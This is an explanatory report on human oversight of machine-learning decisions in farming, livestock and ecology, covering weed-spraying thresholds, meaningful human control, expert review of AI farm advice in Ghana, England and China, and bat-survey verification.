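# Human oversight of machine-learning decisions about crops, livestock, disease and ecosystems

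## How these systems decide and what it means to oversee them

Machine learning is a way of building software from examples instead of hand-written rules. To build a program that can tell a weed from a maize seedling, engineers give it labelled photographs of both, and the program adjusts its internal numbers until its answers match the labels. The resulting model can then sort photographs that nobody has labelled. Farmers, vets, health officials and ecologists use such models to find diseased leaves, pick out sick cattle, count sheep, identify fish and watch for outbreaks. Nawaz, Zaheer and colleagues (2025), in *AI in Agriculture*, reviewed more than 200 research works on crops, livestock and fisheries alone.

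Some of these systems only inform a person, while others open a valve, slow a machine or give an animal an electric pulse without anyone checking the individual decision first. Human oversight is a person's ability to watch a system, understand what it is doing and step in to change or stop it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) say in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that oversight works to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe. The EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2025), similarly calls human involvement "effective" only if it improves outcomes. Someone who watches a machine but cannot change what it does does not meet that standard. Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of control when people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means.

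### From camera to nozzle

In weed control, every step of a machine decision happens within a few metres of field. Farmers traditionally spray the whole field (broadcast spraying), although weeds tend to grow in patches. A targeted sprayer treats only the plants that its model classifies as weeds. According to the American manufacturer John Deere (2025), farmers used its targeted sprayer, See & Spray, on more than five million acres in the 2025 season and cut their use of non-residual herbicide, which kills weeds already standing, by nearly half on average.

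The sequence starts with measurement. The *Precision Agriculture Digital Digest* (2026) reports that the current machine has 36 cameras, which scan roughly 2,500 square feet a second, or an acre about every 17 seconds, while the sprayer moves at up to 15 miles an hour. A plant that the cameras miss never reaches the later steps. *Agronomic and Technical Evaluation of Herbicide Spot Spraying in Maize* reports a trial in which a drone photographed the field before spraying. Late spot spraying achieved only 20% weed control, probably because maize leaves covered the seedlings that had come up after heavy rain, so the sprayer passed over them.

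*Digital Transformation in Smart Farm and Forest Operations Needs Human-Centered AI* (Holzinger, Saranti and colleagues, 2022) describes how a neural network learns to tell crops from weeds. People label each training image as crop or weed, and the network picks out simple elements such as lines and curves, then combines them into the larger shapes that separate the two. It then gives each new plant a score, say 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, for how closely it resembles the weeds in the training photographs, so the score depends on those photographs as well as on the plant.

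The system acts only when a score exceeds a threshold that somebody has set. On See & Spray, the farmer chooses the threshold by picking one of five settings, from "lowest" to "highest". *Optimizing John Deere See & Spray™*, a 2025 factsheet by Avent, Norsworthy and colleagues, shows how this choice affects the spraying of pigweed, a fast-growing weed that often resists herbicides. A plant three inches tall has a 70% chance of being sprayed at the lowest setting, 82% at the medium one and 95% at the highest.

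If the score exceeds the threshold, the onboard processors (John Deere, 2024) signal a single nozzle to spray only that spot.

The last step is feedback. Some of it comes quickly, because the cameras also record how weedy each part of the field is. According to its *See & Spray* page, John Deere will include maps of this kind as standard on its second-generation sprayers from 2027. The rest comes from the field over weeks, as weeds die or survive and set seed. A farmer can respond by changing the setting, and the manufacturer by retraining the model. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, describe the general case as a loop in which each action yields new data, and they insist on keeping prediction, recommendation, decision and execution separate. When the sprayer scores a plant at 0.8, that is a prediction, but the decision to spray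 everything above 0.5 was made by whoever chose the setting, perhaps that morning, before anyone had seen the plant.

### Missed weeds and false alarms

Three measures describe how well such a system sorts. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that it flags, here the share of weeds that get sprayed. Specificity is the share of harmless cases that it correctly leaves alone, here the share of crop plants that stay dry. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are true, here the share of sprayed plants that are weeds. Engineers often call sensitivity "recall" and positive predictive value "precision", as in the weed-robot paper *SPARROW* (2024). John Deere's "sensitivity setting" controls the threshold, and a higher setting means a lower threshold.

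The scores of weeds and crops overlap, so any threshold the farmer chooses will misclassify some plants. For example, a small weed may score 0.4 and an oddly lit soybean 0.5. Lowering the threshold catches more weeds but also sprays more soybeans, and raising it does the reverse. Only a better model or a better picture can reduce both errors at once.

The table shows this for a strip of 10,000 plants. The sensitivities, 70% for the strict threshold and 95% for the lenient one, come from the pigweed example. The specificities, 99% and 95% respectively, are invented for illustration.

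| Threshold | Weeds in the strip | Weeds sprayed | Weeds missed | Crop plants sprayed | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 200 | 140 | 60 | 98 | 59% |
| Lenient | 200 | 190 | 10 | 490 | 28% |
| Lenient | 2,000 | 1,900 | 100 | 400 | 83% |

The last two rows use the same model and the same threshold. Only the number of weeds differs, yet the share of correct sprayings rises from 28% to 83%. If p is the share of plants that are weeds, then

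positive predictive value = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)).

When a model looks for something rare, such as an uncommon disease in a herd or a rare animal in a forest, most of its alarms can be false even if its sensitivity and specificity are good. Cases without the target far outnumber cases with it, so even a modest error rate among them produces more false alarms than correct detections.

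No formula can settle where the threshold belongs, because that depends on how much harm each kind of error does. *Autonomous Agricultural Tractor* (2026), which describes a paddy-field machine, argues that a farmer can recover from a missed weed, whereas a rice plant that the system fails to recognise gets sprayed with herbicide. For pigweed in Arkansas, however, Avent and colleagues recommend at least the "high" setting, because a plant that escapes the first targeted spray will probably be beyond control. After three years of trials, they counted 142 surviving pigweeds an acre at the lowest setting, compared with 18 at the highest and 23 with broadcast spraying. For stray crop plants left over from the previous year, they advise the lowest setting.

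The choice of threshold also determines how much herbicide a farmer uses. In an early maize trial, *Dicotyledon Weed Quantification Algorithm for Selective Herbicide Application in Maize Crops*, raising the threshold cut herbicide use from about 35% of the broadcast amount to about 5%, and then to almost nothing. Savings can come from leaving weeds unsprayed, so a savings figure means little without a count of the weeds left standing.

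### How much to hand over

The same kind of model can be used with very different degrees of human control. The most cautious arrangement is decision support, in which the system recommends and a person decides and acts. In *To Measure or Not*, Baja, Kallenberg and Athanasiadis (2025) trained a model by trial and reward to recommend when a farmer should measure the crop and apply nitrogen, given that each measurement costs money. Its recommendations, which the farmer is free to ignore, followed the critical stages of crop growth, much as an expert's would.

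An alert is narrower because it only reports that a score has passed a threshold and leaves the response open. Disease surveillance relies on alerts from software that scans clinic records or news reports and notifies an epidemiologist when the count of some symptom looks unusual. A dairy farmer who gets a morning list of cows with possible mastitis, an infection of the udder, also has to decide how to respond.

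Under supervised autonomy, the system acts by itself while a person watches and handles the exceptions. For example, ecologists who use automatic cameras in a forest may let software sort the clear photographs by species and send them only the doubtful ones. See & Spray, which operates with a driver in the cab, is another example.

Closed-loop control automates the most, because the system measures, acts and measures again without a person approving the steps in between. A virtual-fencing collar on a cow tracks her position, plays a sound as she nears an invisible boundary and gives an electric pulse if she keeps going. The combine harvester update that John Deere (2025) announced that February uses cameras on the cab to detect patches of weeds in the standing crop, and slows the machine for them. How much it slows depends on the sensitivity the operator has set.

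### Where a person can stand

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, argue that scales like this one, which suggest a gradual shift from human to machine, hide a change in the kind of causal role the person plays. On a well-known scale of automation, one level has the computer act if a person approves, and the next has it act unless the person vetoes in time. Baum and Laux call the approver a gate, because nothing happens without them, and the person with the veto a switch, because the computer acts unless they intervene.

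A person can oversee a system by approving each decision before it takes effect, as when a farmer checks a drone's weed map before releasing it to the sprayer. This gives the person the most direct control, but it takes time and patience. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked psychologists and computer scientists to oversee a system that graded student tests. Many checked every test individually and found this ineffective and frustrating.

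The driver in the cab can shut off the boom if the nozzles are plainly spraying the wrong thing, but cannot judge single plants at an acre every 17 seconds. Faas and colleagues, following earlier work in philosophy, list four things that an effective overseer needs: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, command of their own faculties (which an exhausted driver lacks) and the motivation to do the job properly. The driver has the power to intervene, but it is doubtful that they have enough knowledge, since a missed seedling two inches high is hard to see from a moving cab.

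The remaining form of oversight is to set goals and limits beforehand and review results afterwards. Baum and Laux give the example of emergency braking in a car, which happens too fast for anyone to correct, though a person can adjust the sensitivity threshold in advance and revise it with experience. The See & Spray setting works in the same way. A farmer who walks the rows a week later and finds live pigweed can change only the next pass. One person may well fill all these roles in a single season, but other people are also involved. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of individual outputs from the work of developers who watch for drifting performance and of compliance staff who enforce rules.

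The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* name a similar set of three forms of oversight: human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command. *Human Agency and Oversight* defines being in command as including the freedom not to use the system at all. It also states that intervention in every decision cycle is in many cases "neither possible nor desirable". For systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, the European Commission's *Article 14* page describes oversight as a set of abilities, including interpreting the output correctly, disregarding or reversing it, and stopping the system in a safe state.

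### Meaningful human control

None of these positions guarantees control. Philosophers and lawyers first worked on this problem for autonomous weapons. A soldier who presses a button whenever a light comes on, for example, is present but controls very little. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* recounts the argument that adding a person helps little if the system runs at a pace and scale far beyond human abilities. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposed two conditions that any autonomous system, military or not, must meet.

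The first is tracking. The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of human beings and to the facts that bear on them, even when circumstances change. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate a failure with a model that separated wolves from huskies almost perfectly by detecting snow in the background. It would have classified a husky photographed in snow as a wolf. A weed model could fail in the same way if it learned to classify anything green between the rows as a weed. It would work well in straight rows but would spray the crop wherever the planter had wandered. Tracking requires that the nozzle would have stayed shut if the plant had been a crop and opened if it had been a weed.

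The second condition is tracing. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects. That person need not be present when harm occurs. A drunk driver may be unable to choose responsibly at the moment of the crash, but we trace the crash back to the decision to drink. If a farmer picked the lowest setting knowing what it does to pigweed control, responsibility for the surviving weeds traces to the farmer. If nobody had explained the setting, it may trace to the dealer or the manufacturer, though who pays for the damage is a separate legal question.

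Tracking does not specify whose reasons count. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow that a system may follow the reasons of a designer or a legislator rather than those of its operator, and they accept that a system under meaningful control can still serve bad ends. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) adds that a system can respond perfectly to the reasons closest to it while failing the more distant ones. For example, a sprayer at its lowest setting may do exactly what a cost-conscious operator wants in June but work against the owner's larger aim of keeping resistant weeds off the farm.

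### What is different about living things

Much of the thinking about oversight comes from aviation, weapons, medicine and office decisions. It is harder to apply to fields, herds and forests for several reasons, the first of which is delay. Fertiliser affects yield only months after a farmer applies it, and many states of the crop and soil are costly or impossible to measure in the meantime. *WOFOSTGym* (2025) introduces a crop simulator partly because real seasons are too long for a model to learn by trial and error, and the errors could kill the crop or degrade the soil. Delay also makes human review harder. Someone who oversees a system by its results may get only one informative result a year, and that result also depends on the year's weather.

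Where harm is permanent, most oversight has to happen before the system acts, because intervening afterwards may be too late. A stop button halts a sprayer, but it does not remove herbicide from a soybean or weed seeds from the ground. A culled herd cannot be brought back, and a species that has disappeared from a valley may not return.

Farm conditions also never repeat exactly, so every spring brings some distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a model was trained on and those in which people use it. In *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark of YOLO-Based Weed Detection in Precision Agriculture* (2026), weed detectors averaged 0.603 on a standard accuracy score (1 is perfect) when tested on the dataset they were trained on, and 0.148 on other datasets. Most weed datasets cover little variety, often a single location, growth stage and weed species, according to *On the Transferability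 of Agricultural Weed Detection Under Cross-Field Distribution Shift* (2026). In *Can Synthetic Data Overcome the Generalization Limits of AI-Based Flower and Pod* (2026), a detector for cowpea flowers and pods scored 74.6% on plant varieties absent from its training data, but only about 65% when the change was from one year to another.

Finally, animals and ecosystems can't object to a decision, as a person refused a loan by a computer can. Objections are one way institutions discover their errors. Article 14, as reproduced in *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025), directs oversight at risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and doesn't separately mention animals or ecosystems. *Speciesism in AI* (2025) describes a similar gap in research on AI fairness, which concentrates on human categories such as race and gender and largely ignores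 the ethical status of animals. Someone has to check for errors, such as an overlooked infection in a cow, on behalf of animals and ecosystems. People disagree about who that should be and how much they should leave to the machine.

Some think people should make the decisions with advice from machines, because a farmer, vet or ecologist understands the place and the animal in ways a model does not. Others would let machines act under human supervision, because nobody can approve every spray from every nozzle and a tired approver adds little safety. A third group cares more about who owns and configures the system than about how automatic it is, and wants farmers and communities to control it. Still others want public authorities to set the limits, because resistant weeds, infections and the loss of a species can affect people and land beyond the farm where the decision was made.

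## The view that machines should advise and people should decide

On this view, machine learning should only support decisions, and the people who make them should know the place and be accountable for the result. Many agronomists, applied ecologists and extension services (which bring agricultural knowledge to farmers) hold this view, as do some of the people who build the tools. Nidhi Bhasin heads Digital Green India, the non-profit behind the farm-advice app FarmerChat, and says in The Better India's *A Farmer's Mango Saplings Were Dying* that "technology should support experts, not replace them".

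Much of the case for this view rests on knowledge that is missing from the data. Holzinger and colleagues, who want AI to act as "power steering for the brain", argue that farmers and foresters bring experience and concepts that no AI can supply. They think an experienced expert often needs only a fraction of a second to come up with a prior, the statistical term for an estimate held before seeing new data.

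Some of the missing knowledge is more mundane, such as whether a tractor can get onto the field. In *Grower-in-the-loop AI for Deployable Precision Fertilisation in Sustainable Agriculture*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) set a nitrogen plan for English winter wheat at sowing, using a model of how yield responds to fertiliser. During the season the grower reports problems, and a large language model (a model trained on text that can answer questions and, as an agent, use tools and carry out tasks) rewrites the schedule. An agronomist must approve each change. In 2025–26 the team logged 18 reasons for a change across two farms and two field trials. One was a mistake by the language model. Of the other 17, six were weather delays, four concerned machinery, four budgets and three grain protein. None of the 17 concerned how the wheat would respond to nitrogen, which the yield model predicts.

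The log shows that growers have information the model lacks. It is weaker support for leaving the decision to them, because once a grower reports in the system that the field is waterlogged, the system has that information too. The agronomist contributed by checking the new schedule.

Ecologists put more weight on who is accountable for a decision. Ammar, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and decision support in applied ecology*, warn of cognitive offloading, in which people let fast, off-the-shelf models replace expert judgement for convenience, whether or not the models are better. They want experts to remain responsible for interpreting a model's output. Someone who must defend a decision to a landowner or a minister also has a reason to check it first.

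### Right in general, wrong for this crop

The most damaging mistakes often come from advice that would be correct in a different setting. In July 2026 a 67-year-old farmer named Wu, in the Chinese province of Anhui, asked an AI app for a complete weed and pest plan for his sesame. According to IBTimes UK's *Farmer Follows AI App's Pesticide Advice*, he sprayed the recommended mixture by drone over nearly 25 acres, and by the next morning the crop had died, faster than the weeds. The mixture included fomesafen, which kills broadleaf weeds in soybean fields, and sesame is also a broadleaf plant. The loss was about $22,200. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1654* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed which app or model he used.

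Wu's case is a problem for a loose version of this view, because formally the machine only advised and a person decided. The app displayed a small notice that its answers might be wrong, which Wu said he had not noticed. He was sceptical at first but came to trust the app after a year of useful answers about fertiliser timing and weather. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Having a person decide protects the crop only if that person knows enough to spot the error, or asks someone who does.

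Growth stage causes similar trouble. In *GPT's inaccuracies in agriculture could lead to crop losses and food crises* (2024), Asaf Tzachor and other researchers examined ChatGPT's advice to African farmers, using the versions based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and cautioned against using such models without an expert in between. TechRadar's *Why general-purpose AI falls short in agriculture* describes one of their tests, in which the chatbot named specific herbicides for Nigerian cassava but recommended applying them at a time that would have killed the plants. The article's author is an executive at OneSoil, a farm-software company with an interest in the answer, but it is fair to complain that general chatbots often give advice without first asking for the facts it depends on. The 2024 models are long out of date, but Wu's plan failed in much the same way.

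The purpose of the crop also matters. Milling wheat, used for bread flour, typically needs 13% protein, which extra nitrogen helps it reach, while wheat for animal feed has no such target. In the English pilot, the language model mistakenly treated a farm growing milling wheat as if it grew feed wheat. The agronomist caught the mistake at review and reversed it the same day.

Human advice can be just as generic. Wang and colleagues cite a study of six commercial wheat fields for which Britain's national guide recommended 190 to 210 kg of nitrogen per hectare, while the most profitable rates ranged from 10 to 322 kg. Under the guide, the field with the lowest of those rates would have received at least 180 kg per hectare too much. An adviser who only repeats the guide adds little, so the case for human judgement depends on the adviser knowing the particular field.

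### Pest advice in Ghana

Li, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Pezego-HITL*, describe a system for Ghana that tries to catch such mistakes before advice reaches the farmer ("HITL" stands for human in the loop). A farmer photographs the pest and sends in a report. The software then looks for a past case with advice that an extension officer has already approved. The crop, the pest and the growth stage must all match, or the similarity score is zero. If they do match, the score is

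similarity = 0.6 × match of location + 0.4 × similarity of the damage.

If the score is 0.83 or above, the stored advice goes straight to the farmer. If both parts of the score run from 0 to 1, identical damage contributes only 0.4, so the location match must be at least about 0.72. Advice from a distant district therefore falls below the threshold, however similar the damage looks.

When no past case is close enough, a language model turns the report into a query to a database of pesticide rules, which returns the active ingredients Ghana has registered for that crop and the growth stages and doses at which they may be used. The model then drafts advice and is instructed to recommend only the listed chemicals. A second pass of the model checks the draft against the register, the dose limits and any regional bans, and triggers a rewrite if it finds a violation. An officer who covers the farmer's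 area then approves or edits the draft before the farmer receives it. The officer's corrections also update the stored cases.

So an officer reads every new draft but not every reuse of an old one, which departs from the strict view. The similarity score leaves out the weather, although the drafting model receives the forecast, so advice that an officer approved in a dry week could go out again the day before heavy rain. An error that the officer missed once could also reach every farmer with a matching case.

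Li and colleagues score the system on two measures. The policy alignment rate is strict, because an answer that breaks one rule counts as a failure even if it satisfies all the others:

policy alignment rate = answers that break no rule / all answers.

The agronomic utility rate is the share of practical requirements that an answer meets, such as stating the dose, the dilution and the safety instructions, averaged over all answers. If those were the only three requirements, advice that gave the dose and the dilution but left out protective gloves would score two thirds. Its alignment score would be zero, however, if it left out a waiting period before harvest that the rules require.

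The researchers ran 1,240 simulated pest reports through the full system and four simpler ones. They used GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, and then an open model that an extension service could run on its own computers.

| Set-up | Policy alignment | Agronomic utility | 95% of answers arrive within | Policy alignment, open model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 0.62 | 0.78 | 8.4 s | 0.44 |
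| With text search of documents | 0.71 | 0.84 | 12.1 s | 0.53 |
| With database queries | 0.83 | 0.88 | 14.8 s | 0.68 |
| With automatic critique and rewriting | 0.89 | 0.90 | 28.6 s | 0.79 |
| Full system, with approved cases | 0.94 | 0.95 | 12.9 s | 0.86 |

With the OpenAI model, replacing text search with database queries produced the largest gain in alignment. A text search may find a passage about a chemical without establishing whether a farmer is allowed to use it on a given crop at a given stage. The full system was much faster than the version that critiques every draft because it took 59.6% of its answers from stored cases.

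Even at 0.94, about one answer in 17 broke a rule. Another language model, GPT-5.5 Pro, judged these simulated answers, and no officer reviewed them. Li and colleagues had first compared the model's verdicts with officers' decisions on 135 reports from training workshops. The model flagged 16 of the 19 reports that officers had substantially changed, and wrongly flagged two others. The paper reports an accuracy of 91.9%, but these counts give 96%. The comparison is loose because officers often edited advice for reasons other than a broken rule.

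Those edits are the best evidence in the paper of what a person adds. Officers accepted 116 of the 135 reports without substantive changes. In 16 of the other 19, they changed the choice of pesticide or the dose, often by adding the brand names that local shops sell or the number of millilitres per knapsack sprayer. Nine reports needed stronger safety instructions, and nine needed advice on scouting the field or on weeding. People who hold this view have such local knowledge in mind, and a national register contains little of it. But acceptance doesn't prove that a report was correct, because officers may overlook errors, and 14 of the 30 officers surveyed agreed that they had seen the AI make mistakes.

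Of the 36 farmers who answered a survey, 34 agreed that an officer's check made them trust the advice more. Li and colleagues asked farmers and officers to estimate the losses they had avoided, but did not measure yields, income or pesticide use.

### Counting bats

Expert checking is easier when nobody is waiting for an answer. In the British Bat Survey, which Ammar and colleagues use as their model of good practice, volunteers put out recorders that pick up bat calls. An algorithm called BatDetect2 converts the sound into spectrograms, pictures of pitch over time, and identifies the species. The survey sets the detection threshold to miss fewer calls, which produces more false detections. Ecologists then check the uncertain calls, especially those from species that are rare or hard to tell apart, and the verified calls are used to train the next version of the model.

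The Bat Conservation Trust, a charity, processes and publishes the results, which contribute to national population trends, biodiversity indicators and official assessments of how well each species is doing. A single wrong identification is fairly harmless because no one uses detections to enforce the law. Random errors also tend to cancel out over many recordings.

Consistent errors are more dangerous. If a retrained model detects faint calls that the old one missed, a stable population will seem to grow. Analysts can correct for this by running both versions on the same old recordings, but the survey keeps only selected audio to save storage, so the recordings they need may no longer exist. Ammar and colleagues do not report how many calls the ecologists check or how often they overrule the software. One of the paper's authors works for the Bat Conservation Trust, so the paper is partly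 an insider's account of how the survey should run, and it does not replace a test of the survey.

For the rest of applied ecology, Ammar and colleagues recommend that researchers define a question and work out how much sampling it needs before collecting data. Researchers should prefer an efficient model where it performs as well as a large one, and should test their model on varied public datasets and again in each new setting. The tests should also include data that cannot have been in the model's training set, since a large model with undisclosed training data may score well because it has memorized the test data. Ammar and colleagues want journals and funders to enforce these practices.

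They advise managers and model builders to agree in advance on how well a model must perform, given the harm each kind of error would do. They also separate the threshold for detection from the threshold for action. For example, a score of 0.6 may be enough to send a bat call to an ecologist, but not to stop a building project. Users need to know which version of the model produced a result and how accurate it is for their own species and region, and auditors need records of what a field device discarded. Evidence from the web should come from curated, dated archives. Indigenous peoples and local communities should have authority over the use of data that come from them.

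In *Human-centric skills are essential for the responsible and rigorous application of AI*, Kendall-Bar, Payne and colleagues apply human judgement earlier still, to the choice of whether to use AI at all. In the paper, which grew out of a week-long workshop of 35 experts, they write that AI is "not necessary in every, or even most, situations". They suggest that a familiar statistical method often suits a short, one-off project better than a model that takes months to learn.

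### What field trials have measured

Language models can give good farming advice under favourable conditions. *Can AI Improve Farm Decision-Making?* (Walters, 2026) describes an entry in the University of Nebraska–Lincoln's farm-management competition. Researchers gave ChatGPT-4o data on soil, weather and past performance and followed its advice through the season, next to plots managed by experienced producers. The AI's plot finished in the top third for yield, significantly above the average farmer's. It used irrigation water less efficiently than average, and simple grain-marketing decisions, which the AI did not make, reduced its profit. The researchers occasionally adjusted the AI's advice, so it is unclear from the trial how the model would have done alone. Walters, a co-author of the study, expects such tools to increase demand for advisers who can interpret and refine their output.

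The English wheat trials come closer to testing a model and an expert together. In 2024–25 Wang and colleagues applied the nitrogen plan exactly as the model set it at sowing. Yields did not differ significantly from standard practice at any of the five sites, but protein was lower at all five, significantly so at four. The following season, growers' constraints, the language model and the agronomist all shaped the plan at two of the sites. Those plots received 24.1% and 12.5% less nitrogen than standard practice, and neither yield nor protein differed significantly.

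These results are encouraging, but it is easy to read too much into them. At the site with the larger saving, every rate from 50 kg per hectare upwards gave a yield statistically close to the best, so matching standard practice with 220 kg instead of 290 was not hard. Protein there was 12.9%, just below the usual milling standard. Each treatment had only four plots, and the two seasons' trials used different fields. The study also had no plot where an agronomist adjusted the same plan without a language model, so it could not show that the language model helped.

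Most of the evidence on smallholders concerns whether they like and follow the advice. 60 Decibels' *Smallholder farmers are following AI recommendations* surveyed 450 Kenyan users of FarmerChat, most of whom trusted it. PxD, which advises farmers by phone, randomly assigned coffee farmers to AI-written or human-written messages. In preliminary results, farmers listened to slightly more of the AI-written ones. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers*, a 2026 report on pilot services in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar, surveyed more than 800 farmers. A third said the information was not easy to understand, and farmers with less schooling had more difficulty. Trusting the advice can harm farmers as well as help them, as Wu's sesame shows.

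Governments are expanding AI advice to farmers without waiting for better data. Malaysia has begun to extend Rakan Tani, an AI adviser that reaches rice farmers through WhatsApp, from a ten-week pilot with 42 farmers towards about 110,000. The only yield figure in Malay Mail's *Govt rolls out ‘Rakan Tani’ AI farming tool to boost yields* (2026) is one farmer's report that his harvest rose from four tonnes to nine, which would be a remarkable gain. In *The impact of digital agricultural extension service*, Cole, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) randomised the rollout of an earlier kind of digital advice among 13,675 Indian rice farmers and found a modest rise in yields and fewer crop losses.

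Comparable trials of language models are under way. *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI* (Abate, 2025) is a registered trial in 600 Kenyan villages that runs until March 2027 and will measure yields and income. It does not list pesticide use as an outcome, although bad pesticide advice is the danger experts mention most. *AI Advisory, Risk Communication, and Investment under Uncertainty* (Chamberlin, Gebrekidan and Oyinbo, 2026) is testing with 1,680 maize-growing households in northern Nigeria whether fertiliser advice works better when it explains how uncertain the returns are.

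### Too few experts to ask

The main objection to this view is that expert review is scarcest where farmers most need advice. The Ghanaian officers in the Pezego survey supported an average of 1,481 farmers each, though a few very large caseloads raise that average. Most took between two hours and a day to give a recommendation. Two thirds of the farmers said that before the app they bought sprays from a local shop without advice when they had pests. For them, the realistic alternative to an unchecked chatbot may be a shopkeeper's guess, and a chatbot that is usually right could do less harm than a correct answer that arrives after caterpillars have eaten the crop.

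The farming-advice app FarmerChat illustrates this pressure. When black patches spread over Shiv Kumar Yadav's mango saplings in Varanasi, dealers and neighbours answered too late or too vaguely, while the app replied within seconds. The Better India reports that agronomists validate the app's advice, but at that speed, and with more than a million users, they can hardly be reading each answer before it is sent. They must be checking mostly the source material or samples. According to a World Bank article reposted by eTrade for all, most current deployments follow a stricter norm, in which extension agents or agronomists examine results before they reach farmers.

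Defenders of the view reply that a person need only read the uncertain or high-stakes cases. If each of an officer's 1,481 farmers sent one report a season and the software answered 59.6% from approved cases, as in the simulation, the officer would have about 600 drafts left to read. At ten minutes each, that would take about 100 hours. The officer could manage this if the reports arrived evenly, but in an outbreak they would arrive together.

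Deciding which cases to send to a person is harder. The bat survey can set aside uncertain calls because its software chooses among known species and scores each identification. A language model's advice can read just as well when it is wrong, and nothing in Wu's plan marked it as doubtful. Sorting cases by stakes is safer than sorting them by the model's apparent confidence. A rule could send every herbicide recommendation for a new combination of crop and chemical to an officer, and a database can block many bad ones without an officer's help. Kiến Thức's *Nghe theo AI, nông dân Trung Quốc mất trắng gần 10 hecta* reports that Green Shield, an open model from Nanjing Agricultural University and its partners, checks registrations, permitted crops, doses and bans before it answers. Such a check, with accurate data, should have blocked the fomesafen recommendation.

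A trial can measure whether farmers do better with an adviser between them and the AI. In Ethiopia, researchers are giving FarmerChat to extension agents alone in some villages and to both agents and farmers in others. According to the AEA RCT Registry's *Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia*, the trial covers 317 villages and runs until the end of 2027, and agricultural productivity is one of its main outcomes.

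## The view that machines should act while people supervise

Machinery makers and many growers want machines to act on their own while a person chooses the job, sets the limits, watches, and steps in when something goes wrong. They think that requiring a person to approve each step wastes a machine's main advantages, which are its speed and its ability to keep working when nobody is free.

Much of the argument is about time. TechRadar's *The rise of the autonomous farm*, written by a technology lead at John Deere, points out that weather and plant growth leave narrow windows for many jobs. Labour is also short. In Daily's (2026) interview, *Inside John Deere's tech innovation strategy*, John Deere vice-president Matt Percy says that long harvest days put heavy stress on a single operator. He says automation on the company's X9 combine has raised productivity by up to 20%, with the operator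 still in the cab. Growers also use machines to work longer hours. According to TechTarget's *AI and robotics yield bumper crops down on the farm*, a family farm in Illinois lets a driverless tractor run overnight, and an orchard owner in northern California runs one around the clock.

Machines can also treat plants one at a time, which people can't do fast enough on a large farm. Carbon Robotics makes a tractor-pulled weeder that kills weeds in vegetable fields with lasers. The company's chief executive says it kills 10,000 weeds a minute, which is too fast for anyone to approve each shot. Steve Gill, a California onion grower who used to rely on chemicals and hand weeding, says the machine saves $500 to $1,000 an acre.

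The case for leaving decisions to people also assumes that they have the right experience, and some farmers don't. Paul Windemuller started a dairy in Michigan in 2014, though he had not grown up on a family farm. In *Leading the Herd* (Windemuller, 2025), he admits that he could not tell by looking which cow had lost her appetite or was ready to breed. Less than three years after starting, he installed milking robots and sensors, which picked out the cows to breed or check, often more accurately, in his judgement, than experienced herdsmen. He only partly supports the view that machines should act while people supervise, because he wants AI to help people make better decisions, not to replace them.

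### What the sprayer saves

John Deere's See & Spray is the most widely used example. Once its model classifies a plant as a weed, the nozzle has to open at the right time. At 15 miles an hour the boom moves 22 feet a second, so a nozzle that opens half a second late sprays the ground 11 feet past the weed. Besides the threshold, the operator sets a buffer, which determines how many nozzles open for each weed and for how long. A larger buffer leaves more room for error but sprays more ground.

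The second-generation machine has front-mounted cameras that find targets sooner, and it works in wheat, barley, canola, sugar beet and edible beans as well as maize and soybeans, according to AgriNews' *Deere highlights updated sprayer technology* (2026). It can vary the dose of a fungicide or nutrient with the amount of living plant material it detects. The operator decides whether denser patches get more or less, since dense patches may need more fungicide and thin patches may need more fertiliser to catch up.

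John Deere's savings figures come from customers' fields. The company reported the 2024 figures in *See & Spray™ Customers See 59% Average Herbicide Savings in 2024*, and executives gave the 2026 figures on the call summarised in MarketBeat's *Deere & Company Q4 Earnings Call Highlights*. University researchers have worked on a much smaller scale. Iowa State University Extension's *Precision Spraying Technology* (2024) describes a demonstration on five soybean fields. *Weed population impacts using targeted herbicide applications with a precision sprayer in soybean* (Avent, Norsworthy and colleagues, 2025) reports a three-year trial in Arkansas that compared two sensitivity settings with broadcast spraying on small plots.

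| Season | Where | Saving compared with spraying everything | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | More than 1 million acres | 59% of herbicide | John Deere |
| 2025 | More than 5 million acres | Nearly 50% of non-residual herbicide | John Deere |
| 2026 | About 12 million acres | More than 50% of herbicide | John Deere |
| 2024 | Five Iowa fields, 415 acres | 76% of herbicide (43.9% to 90.6% by field) | Iowa State University Extension |
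| 2022–24 | Arkansas plots, highest sensitivity | 42% of the area at the first spray after emergence, 51% at the second | Avent and colleagues |

The company's averages are plausible given the university results, but savings vary widely from field to field. In Iowa, the saving depended mostly on how weedy the field was. It was about 88% on three fields where the earlier herbicide had kept working despite heavy rain, but only 43.9% on a field with so many weeds that spraying all of it would normally have been justified. Drone and ground photographs showed that the machine had hit the weeds, but the extension service reports no comparison with conventionally sprayed strips.

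John Deere also has a financial stake in how much ground the machine sprays, because it charges $5 for each acre of growing crop left unsprayed. Heavy users can instead buy an unlimited annual licence from 2026. The company says the per-acre fee is tied to the benefit, since a farmer who saves nothing pays nothing. But the fee also rises when the machine misses weeds, because it then leaves more ground unsprayed.

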